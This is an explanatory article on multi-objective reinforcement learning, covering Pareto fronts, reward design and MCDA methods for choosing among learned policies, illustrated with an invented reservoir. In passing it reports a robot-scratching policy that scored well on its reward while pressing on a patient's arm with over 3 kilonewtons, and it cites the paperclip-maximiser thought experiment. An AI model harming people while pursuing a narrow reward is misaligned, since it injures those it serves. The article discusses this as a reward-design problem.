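# Explaining and choosing among learned trade-offs when preferences change

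## Policies, objectives and the set of candidates

Multi-objective reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system learns, by trial and error, to act well on several objectives at once. The objectives usually conflict, so no way of acting is best on all of them, and training often yields a set of alternatives, each a different compromise. Somebody then has to choose one, and an older field, multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA), studies methods that help people choose between options judged on several criteria. The choice is difficult in practice because the people with the authority to make it are rarely the people who trained the system, so they need some way of understanding the alternatives, and their preferences may change.

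Water reservoirs are a common example of a problem with conflicting objectives. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes a lake with dam gates at its outlet. Farmers downstream need water during the irrigation season, so the operator has to store it through the winter and spring. People on the shore want the lake's level to stay within a certain range, and a fuller lake is more likely to flood. Hydropower, navigation and flood protection further downstream add more objectives.

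### Policies and their values

An *objective* is one measure of how well the system performs, where higher is better. A quantity to keep low, such as delay, gets a minus sign. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every situation the system can encounter. For example, a dam's policy might set how far to open the gates based on the water level and the time of year.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the program acts, usually in a simulator, receives a single number called the reward after each action, and adjusts its policy to collect more reward over time. The multi-objective version replaces that number with a list, called the *vector-valued reward*, that has one entry per objective. This can be a small change in the code with large consequences. The dam simulator in *Gym4ReaL* (2025), a suite of test problems for reinforcement learning, has separate reward terms for meeting daily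 demand and preventing overflow, but places them under one stated objective. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Water Management* (Osika, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the rewards for its objectives separate. Its simulation of the Nile basin sets monthly releases from four dams over 20 years, 240 decisions in all, and has four objectives: the irrigation deficits of Egypt and of Sudan, the reliability of the water level behind Egypt's High Aswan Dam, and Ethiopia's hydropower from the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam. Merging these four into a single number would require deciding how much weight each one gets, a dispute on which negotiations between the countries have stalled.

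Each policy $\pi$ has a *value vector*, the list of its expected scores. Hayes and colleagues define it as

$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,\mathbf{r}_1 + \gamma\,\mathbf{r}_2 + \gamma^2\,\mathbf{r}_3 + \dots\,\right]$$

where $\mathbf{r}_1$ is the reward vector that follows the first action, $\mathbf{r}_2$ the one that follows the second, and so on, and $\gamma$ is a factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ marks an average over everything that chance might bring while the system follows policy $\pi$, the starting conditions included, so any single run may turn out quite differently.

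### An invented reservoir

Suppose that engineers training a controller for one reservoir have produced five policies. The example and all its figures are invented. The scores are long-run percentages rather than discounted sums, which does not affect the comparisons.

| Policy (invented) | Irrigation demand met (%) | Years without shoreline flooding (%) | On the Pareto front? | Best under some weighted sum? |
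|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 60 | yes | yes |
| B | 85 | 80 | yes | yes |
| C | 74 | 84 | yes | no |
| D | 60 | 95 | yes | yes |
| E | 70 | 82 | no | no |

A *trade-off* is what is lost on one objective for what is gained on another when one policy replaces another. Going from A to B costs 10 percentage points of irrigation and gains 20 points of flood-free years. Whether that is a good bargain depends on who is asking. Some comparisons, though, need no opinion about farmers or floods, and these are the ones that the notion of *dominance* picks out. Policy $\pi$ dominates policy $\pi'$ when it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one:

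$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi} \succ_P \mathbf{V}^{\pi'} \iff \left(\forall i:\ V_i^{\pi} \ge V_i^{\pi'}\right) \wedge \left(\exists j:\ V_j^{\pi} > V_j^{\pi'}\right)$$

C dominates E because it scores higher on both objectives (74 against 70 and 84 against 82), so nobody who wants more of both has a reason to choose E. No other policy in the table dominates E. B comes closest, scoring 15 points higher on irrigation but 2 points lower on flooding. Dominance depends on which other policies are available, so if the engineers dropped C from the list, E would be worth considering again.

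The *Pareto front* is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. Here it consists of A, B, C and D. From A to D, irrigation falls at every step (95, 85, 74, 60) while flood-free years rise (60, 80, 84, 95), so none of the four can dominate another. Felten (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, uses "Pareto set" for the policies and "Pareto front" for their value vectors, while Hayes and colleagues use "Pareto front" for the policies themselves.

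The Pareto front excludes only E. *Ordering Is Not Deciding* (2026) points out that Pareto analysis helps people order and explore alternatives but cannot single one out, because it contains no measurement of preferences. Pareto analysis also tends to eliminate fewer options as the number of objectives grows. With two objectives, a policy is fairly likely to be worse than some rival on both, but with ten it probably beats each rival on at least one, so a large share of the options can end up undominated.

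### Utility functions and the weighted sum

To get from four policies to one, someone has to bring in a preference. The formal device is a *utility function*, a rule that turns a value vector into one number expressing how much someone wants it. The commonest kind is the weighted sum,

$$u(\mathbf{V}^{\pi}) = \sum_{i} w_i V_i^{\pi}$$

in which the *weights* $w_i$ are positive and add up to 1. A weight has a meaning only relative to the unit and range of its objective. If a utility function gives equal weights to the two percentages in the invented example, A scores 77.5, B 82.5, C 79, D 77.5 and E 76, so B wins. As the weight on irrigation rises from 0 to 1, D is best up to 0.375, B from there to about 0.67, and A above that.

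C never comes first, whatever the weights. On a graph with irrigation on the horizontal axis and flood-free years on the vertical axis, the straight line from D to B drops 0.6 points for every point of irrigation. At C's irrigation score of 74, which is 11 points below B's, the line is at 80 + 0.6 × 11 = 86.6, while C is at 84. Every point on the line is an average of B and D in some proportion, so its weighted sum is the same average of their weighted sums and cannot exceed the better of the two. C has the same irrigation score as the point directly above it on the line but a lower score for flood-free years, so it cannot beat both B and D. Algebra gives the same result, since C beats B only if the weight on irrigation is below 4/15, or about 0.27, and beats D only if that weight is above 0.44.

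This matters because many preferences are not weighted sums. For example, a council might insist on at least 82% flood-free years and, given that, want as much irrigation as it can get. It should choose C. Its preference is reasonable and easy to state, yet no choice of weights expresses it for these policies.

Researchers handle this with a *coverage set*, which contains a best policy for every utility function in a stated family. *Multi-objective decision-theoretic planning* (Roijers, 2016) describes it as a set of policies that covers all possible preferences between the objectives, and the family determines which preferences count as possible. If the family contains every utility function that goes up when any objective goes up, the set has to represent the whole Pareto front. If it contains only weighted sums, a smaller set is enough. This is the *convex coverage set*, which in the invented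 example is A, B and D. *Thinking in Trade-Offs* (Röpke, 2026) gives the same case for a traffic signal scored on negative delay and on safety. None of the settings (−10, 9), (−8, 7) and (−9, 7.5) dominates another, but an even mixture of the first two averages (−9, 8), which beats the third.

If the operator could choose at random at the start, running B with probability 0.56 and D with probability 0.44, the expected scores would be 74 and 86.6, and this lottery would dominate C. Where such randomised policies are allowed, the convex coverage set is also enough to build a best policy for non-linear preferences, provided those preferences apply to average results. Hayes and colleagues warn against allowing randomised policies everywhere, because a dam policy with some chance of emptying the lake onto the town below is unacceptable however good its other outcomes. Röpke cites accountability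 and interpretability, as well as safety, as reasons to prefer deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same circumstances. The invented reservoir permits only the policies in its table, with no lotteries between them, so C stays on the front.

### How training yields a set

The most direct way to obtain several policies is to train several times. The engineer fixes a set of weights, runs an ordinary single-objective algorithm on the weighted reward, then changes the weights and trains again. Hayes and colleagues call these methods "outer loop". *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (Mone, Osika and colleagues, 2026) still uses this approach for its harder test problems. It trains a population of policies, each on its own weight vector, partly because this resembles the trial and error practitioners already use to set weights.

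The invented reservoir illustrates the method's two weaknesses. Suppose the engineers use nine weights on irrigation, from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, and every run succeeds. The first three runs produce D, the next three B and the last three A. Six of the nine runs repeat an earlier result, and none produces C. Algorithms that choose the next weights based on earlier results can avoid much of this repetition, but no choice of weights will produce C.

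Finding C takes a different formula. Felten discusses one, the Chebyshev function, which measures how far a policy falls short of an ideal point on each objective, multiplies each shortfall by a weight, and keeps only the largest result as the policy's score. A lower score is better. With (100, 100) as the ideal and weights of 0.4 on irrigation and 0.6 on flooding, C scores 10.4, B 12, D 16 and A 24, so the function picks C. A weighted sum with the same weights picks B. *Divide and Conquer*, by Röpke, Reymond and colleagues, addresses the general problem of learning a Pareto front. Its method, which Röpke describes at length, splits the search into a sequence of constrained single-objective problems. It can reach the inward-bending parts of a front, where policies like C sit, and at each step it gives an upper bound on how far away any undiscovered solution can be.

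Other algorithms avoid the repeated runs. Pareto Q-learning, from 2014, stores a set of undominated value vectors for each situation and action instead of a single estimate. It works well on small problems, but it relies on tables, and Felten reports that attempts to extend it to neural networks have run into difficulty. A more common approach today is to train one network, called a *preference-conditioned policy*, that takes the desired trade-off as an input and adapts its behaviour to it. Röpke describes the usual training method, which samples many weight vectors and feeds each to the network along with the current situation.

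Every algorithm only approximates the true front, so the *candidate set*, the policies that a decision maker is shown, can differ from it. In the Nile study, Osika and colleagues compared three multi-objective learning algorithms with an evolutionary method that water engineers already use. They measured hypervolume, roughly the volume of outcomes that a set of policies matches or beats, counted from a fixed poor reference point. The evolutionary method returned 327 policies on average. The best learning algorithm returned 41 and reached 68% of the evolutionary method's hypervolume, and the other two did far worse. A government shown only those 41 policies could not have told from them that better compromises existed. However, a set of 327 is too large for a decision maker to read through one policy at a time.

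### When preferences enter, and whose they are

A preference can be introduced before learning (*a priori*), during it, or after it (*a posteriori*). In the invented example, a council that states equal weights in advance gets policy B from a single training run. It never finds out that it could have had 10 more points of irrigation in exchange for 20 fewer points of flood-free years.

Users can state their preferences interactively during learning. Hayes and colleagues describe an algorithm called Q-steering, in which the user chooses a target combination of scores and the program mixes simple policies to get as close to it as possible. The user can look at what those policies achieve and move the target, and the program adjusts immediately. Other systems ask the user during learning which of two results is better.

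*Choice after learning* means selecting a policy once the available trade-offs are known. Sometimes the utility function becomes explicit after training, as when market prices are announced, and a computer can work out which policy earns the most. More often, a person picks from the candidates without stating their utility function. Hayes and colleagues place the reservoir in this second group because capturing every interested party's preferences in advance would be difficult if not impossible, but a local council or government can decide once it has seen the options.

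The council is then the *decision maker*, the person or body with the authority to choose a policy and answer for it. The engineers build the simulator, define the objectives and train the policies. They can easily end up deciding more than they should, because an engineer who writes a single combined reward is making assumptions about what the decision maker prefers and guessing how a change in the reward will change the behaviour. A *stakeholder* is anyone with an interest in the outcome, whether or not they decide. The farmers below the invented dam, who might well want A, and the households on its shore, who might well want D, are stakeholders without the authority to choose. The roles can overlap (an engineer may live by the lake), but an explanation written for people in one role can be useless to those in another.

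### The options, the choice and the behaviour

People who ask for an explanation of such a system may have any of three things in mind.

They may want to understand the options before choosing one. They may ask what is attainable, how much irrigation is lost for each extra flood-free year, and why nothing in the table offers 90 on both objectives. These questions concern the whole candidate set. *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?* (Osika, Zatarain Salazar et al., 2023) surveys methods that address them, including ways to visualise a set of solutions and mine it for patterns.

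A farmer who hears that the council has chosen policy B may ask why it did not choose A. The answer has to include both the trade-off between the two policies, which is in the table, and the preference that led the council to accept that trade-off. Only the council can supply this preference, because it cannot be worked out by analysing the policies.

Or they may want to know why the current policy opened the gates on a dry morning in April, or what it does in the third year of a drought. The value vector explains little of this behaviour. Mone and colleagues give a small example in which a submarine trades the value of treasure against the time needed to reach it. Neighbouring policies on the Pareto front have similar scores, but one heads left and the next heads right, which would matter a great deal if the waters on one side belonged to another country. *TREX* (2026) explains behaviour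 through trajectories, the sequences of situations and actions that a policy produces when it runs. The workflow of Mone and colleagues also starts from trajectories and flags pairs of policies that score alike but act differently. It cannot determine whether the difference matters, because that depends on what the stakeholders care about beyond the objectives that the engineers wrote down.

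## The case for showing decision makers a set of policies

The common practice is to train one policy, not a set. Engineers write a single reward that combines everything they care about, train on it, watch how the policy behaves, and adjust the reward until the behaviour looks acceptable. For a reservoir, the reward might include a large penalty for a flood, a smaller one for each day of unmet irrigation demand, and a bonus for electricity. Hayes and colleagues make five arguments against this way of working:

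- Tuning is a partly blind search, because the engineers see only the policies they happen to try.
- It leaves engineers with a judgement that belongs to the people responsible for the outcome.
- It buries the reasons for a decision in one number.
- Some preferences do not fit into a combined reward.
- When preferences change, the engineers have to start again.

### Searching by trial and error

Suppose the engineers of the invented reservoir start with a weight of 0.8 on irrigation. Training gives them policy A, which keeps the shore free of flooding in 60% of years. They lower the weight to 0.7 and get A again, then to 0.6 and get B, which raises the figure to 80%. That looks acceptable, so they stop without having seen C or D. If the council needs 82%, B falls short, and lowering the weight further leads only to D, which meets the target but supplies 14 points less irrigation than C. Hayes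 and colleagues describe this problem when they warn that an acceptable policy can be arbitrarily far from the best one.

In a real example, researchers in two studies trained a controller for a wet clutch, which should engage quickly and smoothly. The first study used a single reward and got acceptable results. The second used several utility functions with different settings, and some of the resulting policies were better than any from the first. These studies show that tuning can miss better policies, but not how often this happens.

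The evidence on how people tune rewards is better. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 experts and found that 92% had used trial and error for their most recent reward. They then asked 30 experts to train an agent in a small grid world. The agent has to drink before it can eat, and the aim is to spend as many steps as possible without hunger. The reward had only four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Even so, 53% of the experts wrote a reward whose best policy differed significantly from what they intended. They tended to score each situation by how good it looked on its own, whereas the algorithm adds up rewards over time. If quenched thirst earns too high a reward, for example, the best policy is to stand by the water and keep drinking.

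Since then, language models have taken over much of this work. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes the reward code, the system trains policies on it, and the model revises the code based on the results. In one run, the model wrote eight rewards for a task where a robot arm presses a button, and the policies trained on them succeeded between 0% and 89% of the time. The system kept the best and continued from it. Most of the rewards these systems write are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the weights.

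The search therefore takes much less manual work than it did in 2021, and it covers more ground. But a system that keeps only the highest-scoring candidate discards every other compromise it finds. The benchmark tasks also have one official score each, so the results cannot show how well automated tuning would serve a council whose members disagree about floods and crops.

### Who makes the judgement

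Engineers who set weights for a council have to guess what it wants, and the effects of the weights are also hard to predict. Hayes and colleagues point out that doubling the reward for power output does not necessarily double the output. In the invented reservoir, the first cut in the irrigation weight changed nothing, but the second raised the share of flood-free years by 20 points.

Researchers have begun to study practitioners who work from someone else's preferences. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), practitioners chose between ready-made reward functions on behalf of another stakeholder, such as a domain expert. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), they had the harder job of setting the reward's weights themselves. Eleven people with advanced degrees tuned the eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated landing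 task, to match the preferences of an expert (one of the researchers). They could watch 15 pairs of video clips and see which clip in each pair the expert preferred.

Five participants saw the total reward that their weights gave to each clip. The other six also saw a score between −1 and 1 for how well the weights agreed with the expert's choices. The researchers then trained agents on the final rewards. On average, the agents landed on the pad in 20% of attempts for the group without the agreement score and 63% for the group with it. The first group adjusted the weights about 50 times and the second about 44 times. The size of the difference in landing rates is very uncertain, because there were so few participants and the standard error was nearly 20 percentage points in each group. Still, the first group's low success rate suggests that trained people can fail to turn another person's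 preferences into weights, even when they are shown those preferences with examples.

In the same study, Muslimani and colleagues also tried a possible remedy that involves no set of policies. They trained a reward model directly on comparisons between clips, which replaces the engineer's hand-set weights with the judgement of whoever compares the clips. However, someone who compares two clips of a reservoir learns little about what is attainable, such as how much irrigation would have to be given up for an extra flood-free year.

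Council members could also sit with the engineers and judge each trial policy themselves. The engineers would then not have to guess the council's preferences, so this part of the argument depends on a division of labour that an organisation could change. But the council would still see one policy at a time and could not tell whether the next attempt would have been better.

### The vase and the dog

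Hayes and colleagues show how a single combined reward can hide the reasons for a decision. In their example, a household robot has run into a vase and broken it, and the owner asks why. One way to answer is to work out what the robot expected from an alternative, such as swerving. If the robot learned from a single combined reward, the correct but nearly useless answer is that swerving would have reduced the value by 3.451.

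Suppose instead that the robot has a separate estimate for each objective. It can then answer that swerving would have cut the chance of breaking the vase to almost zero, but raised the chance of hitting the family dog by 0.5%. The owner can dispute either the *estimate* or the *valuation*. The estimate is wrong if, say, the dog was asleep in another room and the robot overestimated the risk. The valuation is wrong if the estimate is right, but a bump from a small robot would only annoy the dog and the owner would gladly accept that risk to save the vase.

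Some invented penalties show why the single number cannot separate these. Let $v$ be the penalty for breaking the vase, $d$ the penalty for hitting the dog, and $p$ the increase in the chance of hitting it. If swerving is certain to save the vase, then

$$\text{loss from swerving} = p\,d - v$$

With $v = 10$, a risk of $p = 0.005$ and a penalty of $d = 2690.2$ give a loss of 3.451. A risk ten times as high, $p = 0.05$, and a penalty a tenth as large, $d = 269.02$, give the same loss. An owner who sees only the loss cannot tell whether the robot is too pessimistic about the dog's movements or too protective of the dog.

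The right repair depends on what went wrong. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) describes a cycle in which people review a system's behaviour and then adjust the part at fault. If the system made a trade-off that people reject, the overseer selects another policy without retraining. If an estimate was wrong, the system needs more training on the same objectives. If the review reveals a missing objective, the engineers have to change the system itself.

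Designers also often choose penalties with little justification. Mannion, Heintz and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective Decision Making for Trustworthy AI*, ask whether a self-driving car that hits a piece of street furniture should receive −10, −100 or −1,000,000. A difference of 3.451 between two sums of such figures therefore has no unit an owner could interpret.

Engineers can still train on a combined reward that adds up the penalties while recording vase collisions and dog collisions separately. Eureka, one of the systems in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, already gives its language model statistics on each component of the reward. The vase example is therefore a strong argument for keeping separate estimates, but a much weaker one for training many policies, because the owner's question is about two actions open to one robot.

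### Is one number enough?

The claim that a combined reward cannot express every preference is part of a larger dispute. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that intelligence, with all its abilities, can arise from maximising a reward, which it defines as a single number. Its example is AlphaZero, a program that received +1 for winning a game of Go, −1 for losing, and nothing before the end. AlphaZero learned openings, tactics and the balance of attack and defence without a separate goal for any of them. The paper also argues that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and attitudes to risk, and that learning with several objectives is a special case that a solution to the general problem will cover.

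Vamplew and colleagues, many of whom also worked on the guide by Hayes and colleagues, reply that the single reward is the special case. It is a list of rewards with one entry, so a method for lists also handles single rewards, but not the reverse. They also point out that weighted sums miss policies such as C, and that a single number cannot represent strict priorities, such as putting safety first and letting comfort decide only between equally safe options.

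The point about strict priorities is a theorem about scores that vary continuously, so it matters less for a short list. Anyone can rank five policies and number them from 5 down to 1. A council that puts flooding strictly first would choose D, and D also has the best weighted sum when the weight on irrigation is low enough.

Non-linear preferences cause more trouble in practice. Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon (2024), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning: an ethical perspective*, imagine a company that delivers to two clients. It wants to make as many deliveries as possible without neglecting either client, so its utility is the smaller of the two totals. A delivery to the first client brings the reward (1, 0) and a delivery to the second brings (0, 1). If an engineer scores each delivery by the smaller entry in its reward, every delivery scores 0 and the agent gets no signal to learn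 from. Five deliveries to each client should score 5, but the separate scores add up to 0. Hayes and colleagues describe this problem as a non-linear utility function breaking the additivity of the reward.

An engineer can fix this particular case by giving the reward at the end of the run and including the running totals in the policy's input. Silver and colleagues go further and observe that, in principle, a suitably chosen reward can induce any behaviour, including C. Rewarding every action that C would take would produce C, but nobody could write that reward without already having C.

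In much of this dispute, the two sides are addressing different questions. In a footnote, Silver and colleagues distinguish their hypothesis from the older idea that rewards can represent all goals. They claim that abilities emerge from pursuing almost any goal in a rich enough world, and suggest that even a reward for collecting round pebbles might be enough. Knowing that a controller would become clever under many different rewards doesn't help a council, which needs a controller that makes an acceptable compromise. Vamplew and colleagues make a related point about safety when they compare the pebble collector to a well-known thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine, told to make paperclips, consumes everything else to do it.

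Hayes and colleagues also argue for keeping objectives separate on ethical grounds, because many people find it unacceptable to add moral considerations to economic ones. Separate scores do not remove this difficulty entirely. If the council chooses B over A, it gives up 10 points of irrigation for 20 points of flood-free years, which implies that it values each flood-free point at no less than half a point of irrigation. The council has still weighed one objective against the other, but it has done so knowingly and in public.

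### When preferences change

Finally, a set of policies helps when people change their minds. If the council chose B and now wants D, it can switch at once, provided D is already stored. With a tuned reward, the engineers have to find new weights and train again. Mannion and colleagues consider changes in legislation as well as changes of opinion. Hayes and colleagues mention military purchasing, where no government can expect today's decision to be the best one in fifteen years, though they add that switching plans also has heavy costs.

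A stored set of policies is more useful the more often preferences change and the more effort retraining takes. Retraining may be harder than it sounds. Booth and colleagues found that 68% of their experts had written rewards that suited their own algorithm or settings and did worse with others. Engineers who return to a project years later with newer software may find that the old reward no longer produces the old behaviour, let alone a predictable variation on it. But a stored set helps only if the new preference concerns the objectives that the engineers trained on.

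### Separate scores or a whole set

The five arguments do not all support the same conclusion. The vase example calls for separate scores, which can be reported for a single policy. A single policy is also enough for preferences that do not fit a weighted sum, as long as someone can state them before training. For example, a council that asks for 82% flood-free years at the outset could get C from one training run that maximises irrigation subject to that limit.

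The other three arguments do require several policies. Nobody can tell a good compromise from a merely acceptable one without seeing the alternatives. A council that receives one policy can accept or reject it, but the engineers have already made the trade-off. And switching quickly requires having another policy ready. These arguments also depend on separate scores for each objective, because a council given a single number for each policy would pick the highest and accept whatever weights produced that score.

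### Preferences that are known in advance

If the decision maker's preference is known, a set of policies is unnecessary. Deschamps and colleagues describe a passenger in a self-driving car who is short of money, in no hurry, and has a bad back. The passenger gives speed a weight of 0.1, cost saving 0.5 and comfort 0.4. At a speed bump, braking brings rewards of −0.4, 0.4 and 2.1 on these objectives, and accelerating brings 5, −0.2 and −1. The weighted sums are 1 for braking and 0 for accelerating, so the car should brake. Ordinary single-objective methods can learn to do so.

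This works only if the weights mean what the passenger thinks they mean. Suppose the engineers had recorded speed in a unit a third of the size. The speed rewards would be −1.2 and 15, and the same weights would favour accelerating, by 1.0 to 0.92. The answer would change even though the passenger's back was no better. Saying that comfort matters four times as much as speed therefore doesn't give a computer a usable preference unless the units of both are also specified.

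A preference is known in the required sense when it has units, as when a contract or a market sets a price for each objective. If those prices are also stable, there is little reason to show decision makers a set of policies. Public decisions about water rarely meet these conditions.

### The cost of a set

Deschamps and colleagues accept that learning several policies takes more computation than learning one, and that the full Pareto front can be too large to compute. The usual solution is to use what is already known about the preference. For example, if the preference is a weighted sum of the objectives, a method can learn only the convex coverage set.

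Tuning also takes a lot of computing. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gives an example of a search budget with five rounds, ten candidate rewards in each, and a million simulated steps for each candidate. That search trains 50 policies and may keep only one. Training once on each of 50 weight vectors would take about as much computing and give the council policies to choose from. This comparison slightly favors the set, because many rewards need extra terms to make learning possible, and engineers may have to tune those terms before they can train the set. Learning algorithms can also produce a poor set, as the Nile study by Osika and colleagues showed.

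A large set of policies is also hard to read. The evolutionary method in that study returned hundreds of policies for only four objectives, and Hayes and colleagues mention an analysis of buying a single tank that involved some seventeen objectives. Nobody can hold hundreds of policies in mind, and a council that receives all of them may choose worse than one that receives five. Someone has to shorten the list, and methods from MCDA can help, but whoever shortens it also makes part of the decision. If engineers dropped C from the invented table because no weighted sum favours it, a council that needs 82% would lose its best option.

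### Who picks the objectives

Engineers usually choose the objectives too, so they have decided a lot before decision makers see any policies. The invented reservoir is scored on years without shoreline flooding, so a year in which one garden floods counts the same as a year in which a hundred houses flood. Its irrigation score is a percentage of total demand, so a policy that leaves one village dry can look as good as one that shares the shortage equally. Choosing among policies A, B, C and D cannot correct for what these scores leave out.

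The choice of objectives also determines which policies the council sees. Policy E is off the Pareto front because C beats it on both scores. If E generates more electricity than C and the engineers add electricity as a third objective, no policy dominates E and it returns to the front. Leaving electricity out would therefore remove a legitimate option from the council's choices.

The same can happen to objectives that everyone would agree on. In one task from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a robot has to scratch a patient's itch. One policy scored well on the task's standard reward even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. Scoring each part of that reward separately would not have helped if none of the parts measured the force.

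Mannion and colleagues suggest reducing the engineers' influence by having the system record only whether an event happened, as a 1 or a 0, while a separate process settles how good or bad the event is. The engineers would no longer have to decide whether a collision is worth −10 or −1,000,000. They would still have to decide what counts as a collision, since someone has to define the events, as Mannion and colleagues acknowledge.

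Vamplew and colleagues expect people to get the objectives wrong, at least the first time. They note that engineers are unlikely to be ethicists or lawyers and may not be responsible for the system in use. Their review cycle therefore allows new objectives to be added, although adding one means changing the system and training it again.

These answers reduce the problem but don't solve it. A list of objectives is at least easier to challenge than a set of weights. A farmer who reads "irrigation demand met (%)" can ask whose demand it refers to, but would find little to question in an irrigation weight of 0.6. That question is most useful before training, when adding an objective takes a few lines of code, but the council and the farmers have usually not seen anything to object to by then.

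## Choosing from the set with multi-criteria decision analysis

The invented council has to pick one of the five policies in its table. MCDA methods differ mainly in how they treat *compensation*, which is whether a large enough gain on one objective can make up for a loss on another. A farmers' cooperative might tolerate a few more floods if the harvest improved enough, but a family whose house floods might not accept any amount of irrigation in exchange. A method that suits the cooperative can therefore give the wrong answer for the family. The council acts here as a single decision maker, although its members may disagree.

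### Additive value models

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out the theory of additive value models in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). Such a model values each objective separately and adds up the results:

$$U(\pi) = \sum_i k_i\, v_i\left(V_i^{\pi}\right)$$

The function $v_i$ converts the score on objective $i$ to a scale from 0, for the worst score in the table, to 1, for the best. The weights $k_i$ add up to 1. In the simplest version each $v_i$ is a straight line, so a score halfway between worst and best gets 0.5.

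A common technique for setting the weights is *swing weighting*. The council imagines a policy with the worst score on every objective, which in the invented table means 60% of irrigation demand met and 60% of years without flooding. It then decides which objective it would most like to raise to the best score, 95% in both cases. Suppose it picks flood-free years, gives that improvement, or swing, 100 points, and judges the swing in irrigation to be worth 80. Dividing each by their total gives weights of 0.56 and 0.44. B then scores 0.63, C and D about 0.56 each, E 0.48 and A 0.44, so the council should choose B.

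The figure of 80 does not have to be exact. Both objectives have a range of 35 points here, so swing weights rank the policies in the same way as weights on the percentages themselves. With a weight $w$ on irrigation and $1-w$ on flood-free years, the weighted sums of the three policies that can win are

$$\begin{aligned} A &: 95w + 60(1-w) = 60 + 35w \\ B &: 85w + 80(1-w) = 80 + 5w \\ D &: 60w + 95(1-w) = 95 - 35w \end{aligned}$$

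A beats B when $30w > 20$, which means $w > 0.667$. B beats D when $40w > 15$, which means $w > 0.375$. B therefore wins when $w$ is between 0.375 and 0.667, A wins above that range, and D wins below it. With flooding at 100 points, B would still have won if the council had given irrigation anything between 60 and 200.

C cannot win with straight-line value functions, but the additive model also allows curved ones. Suppose orchards start to die when farms get less than about three-quarters of their water. The council might then give irrigation a value of 0 at 60%, 0.8 at 74%, 0.9 at 85% and 1 at 95%. With equal weights and a straight line for flooding, C scores 0.743, B 0.736, and A and D 0.5 each. C wins narrowly because most of the value of irrigation now lies in the range between D and C.

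Additive models assume full compensation, meaning that any loss in one objective can be offset by gains in others. *Multiple Criteria Decision Aiding by Constructive Preference Learning* (Słowiński, 2023) points out that they also assume the objectives are independent with respect to preferences. If the farms pump their water with electricity from the dam, extra irrigation is worth little in a policy that generates no power. An additive model would miss this because it values each objective separately.

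### Why a weight is not a measure of importance

Whether equal weights treat irrigation and flood protection as equally important depends on the units, as with the car passenger's weights. Suppose the engineers report irrigation in millions of cubic metres a year, and full demand is 400.

| Policy (invented) | Irrigation (million m³) | Flood-free years (%) | Equal weights, irrigation in % | Equal weights, irrigation in million m³ |
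|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 380 | 60 | 77.5 | **220** |
| B | 340 | 80 | **82.5** | 210 |
| C | 296 | 84 | 79 | 190 |
| D | 240 | 95 | 77.5 | 167.5 |
| E | 280 | 82 | 76 | 181 |

Equal weights select B when irrigation is measured as a percentage and A when it is measured in millions of cubic metres, although the policies are the same. One percentage point of irrigation is 4 million cubic metres, so in the new unit it counts four times as much as a percentage point of flood-free years. This is equivalent to a weight of 0.8 on irrigation when both are percentages, which is in the interval where A is selected. To keep the original weighting in the new unit, the council would have to put 0.2 on irrigation and 0.8 on flooding.

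Converting every objective to a scale from 0 to 1 removes the units, but the weights then depend on the range of scores in the table. Suppose a new safety rule excludes A. Irrigation now ranges from 60 to 85 and flood-free years from 80 to 95. B has the best irrigation and the worst flooding, and D has the reverse. If the council keeps its weight of 0.56 on flooding, D beats B by 0.56 to 0.44, even though neither policy has changed. If the council answers the swing questions again, consistently with its earlier answers, the 25-point swing in irrigation gets a weight of 0.57 and the 15-point swing in flooding gets 0.43, so B wins as before. This is why the questions in swing weighting are about specific improvements.

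### Even swaps

Council members who find weights too abstract can use a method from *Even Swaps* (1998), by John Hammond, Keeney and Raiffa. The method works directly on the table and needs no formula. The council first removes any dominated policy, here E. It then takes two of the remaining policies and adjusts one until they tie on one objective, asking each time how much of the other objective would exactly offset the change.

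Suppose the council is comparing B, at (85, 80), with D, at (60, 95), and considers 15 more points of flood-free years worth 20 points of irrigation. B is then exactly as good as an imaginary policy at (65, 95). The imaginary policy ties with D on flooding, so the council can ignore that objective, and it has 5 more points of irrigation than D. B is therefore better than D.

Two more swaps eliminate C and A, leaving B. If 4 more points of flood-free years are worth 5 of irrigation, B becomes (80, 84) and beats C, at (74, 84). If raising A's flood-free years from 60 to 80 is worth 25 points of irrigation, A becomes (70, 80) and loses to B. The judgements can again be rough. D would win the first comparison only if the council would give up more than 25 points of irrigation for the 15 points of flood-free years, which corresponds to a weight on irrigation below 15/40, or 0.375.

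Even swaps also assume compensation, because a council cannot make the swap if it thinks no amount of irrigation would make up for a flood. Unlike the straight-line model, the method lets the rate of exchange vary across the table. Its weakness is the number of judgements it can require. Reducing $n$ policies with $m$ objectives to a single column can take $(n-1)(m-1)$ swaps, which is 3 for the four undominated policies here but 978 for the 327 policies and four objectives of the Nile study.

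### Floors and reference points

A floor is a minimum level on one criterion that better results on other criteria can't make up for. The council's earlier floor of 82% flood-free years eliminates A and B, and C has the most irrigation of the remaining three.

The result can be sensitive to the floor. Any floor above 60 and up to 80 selects B, one above 80 and up to 84 selects C, and one above 84 and up to 95 selects D. Raising the floor from 80 to 81 therefore reduces irrigation by 11 points. That may be unavoidable if 81% is a legal limit, but a council that chose its floor only because it was a round number should look at the neighbouring policies before committing.

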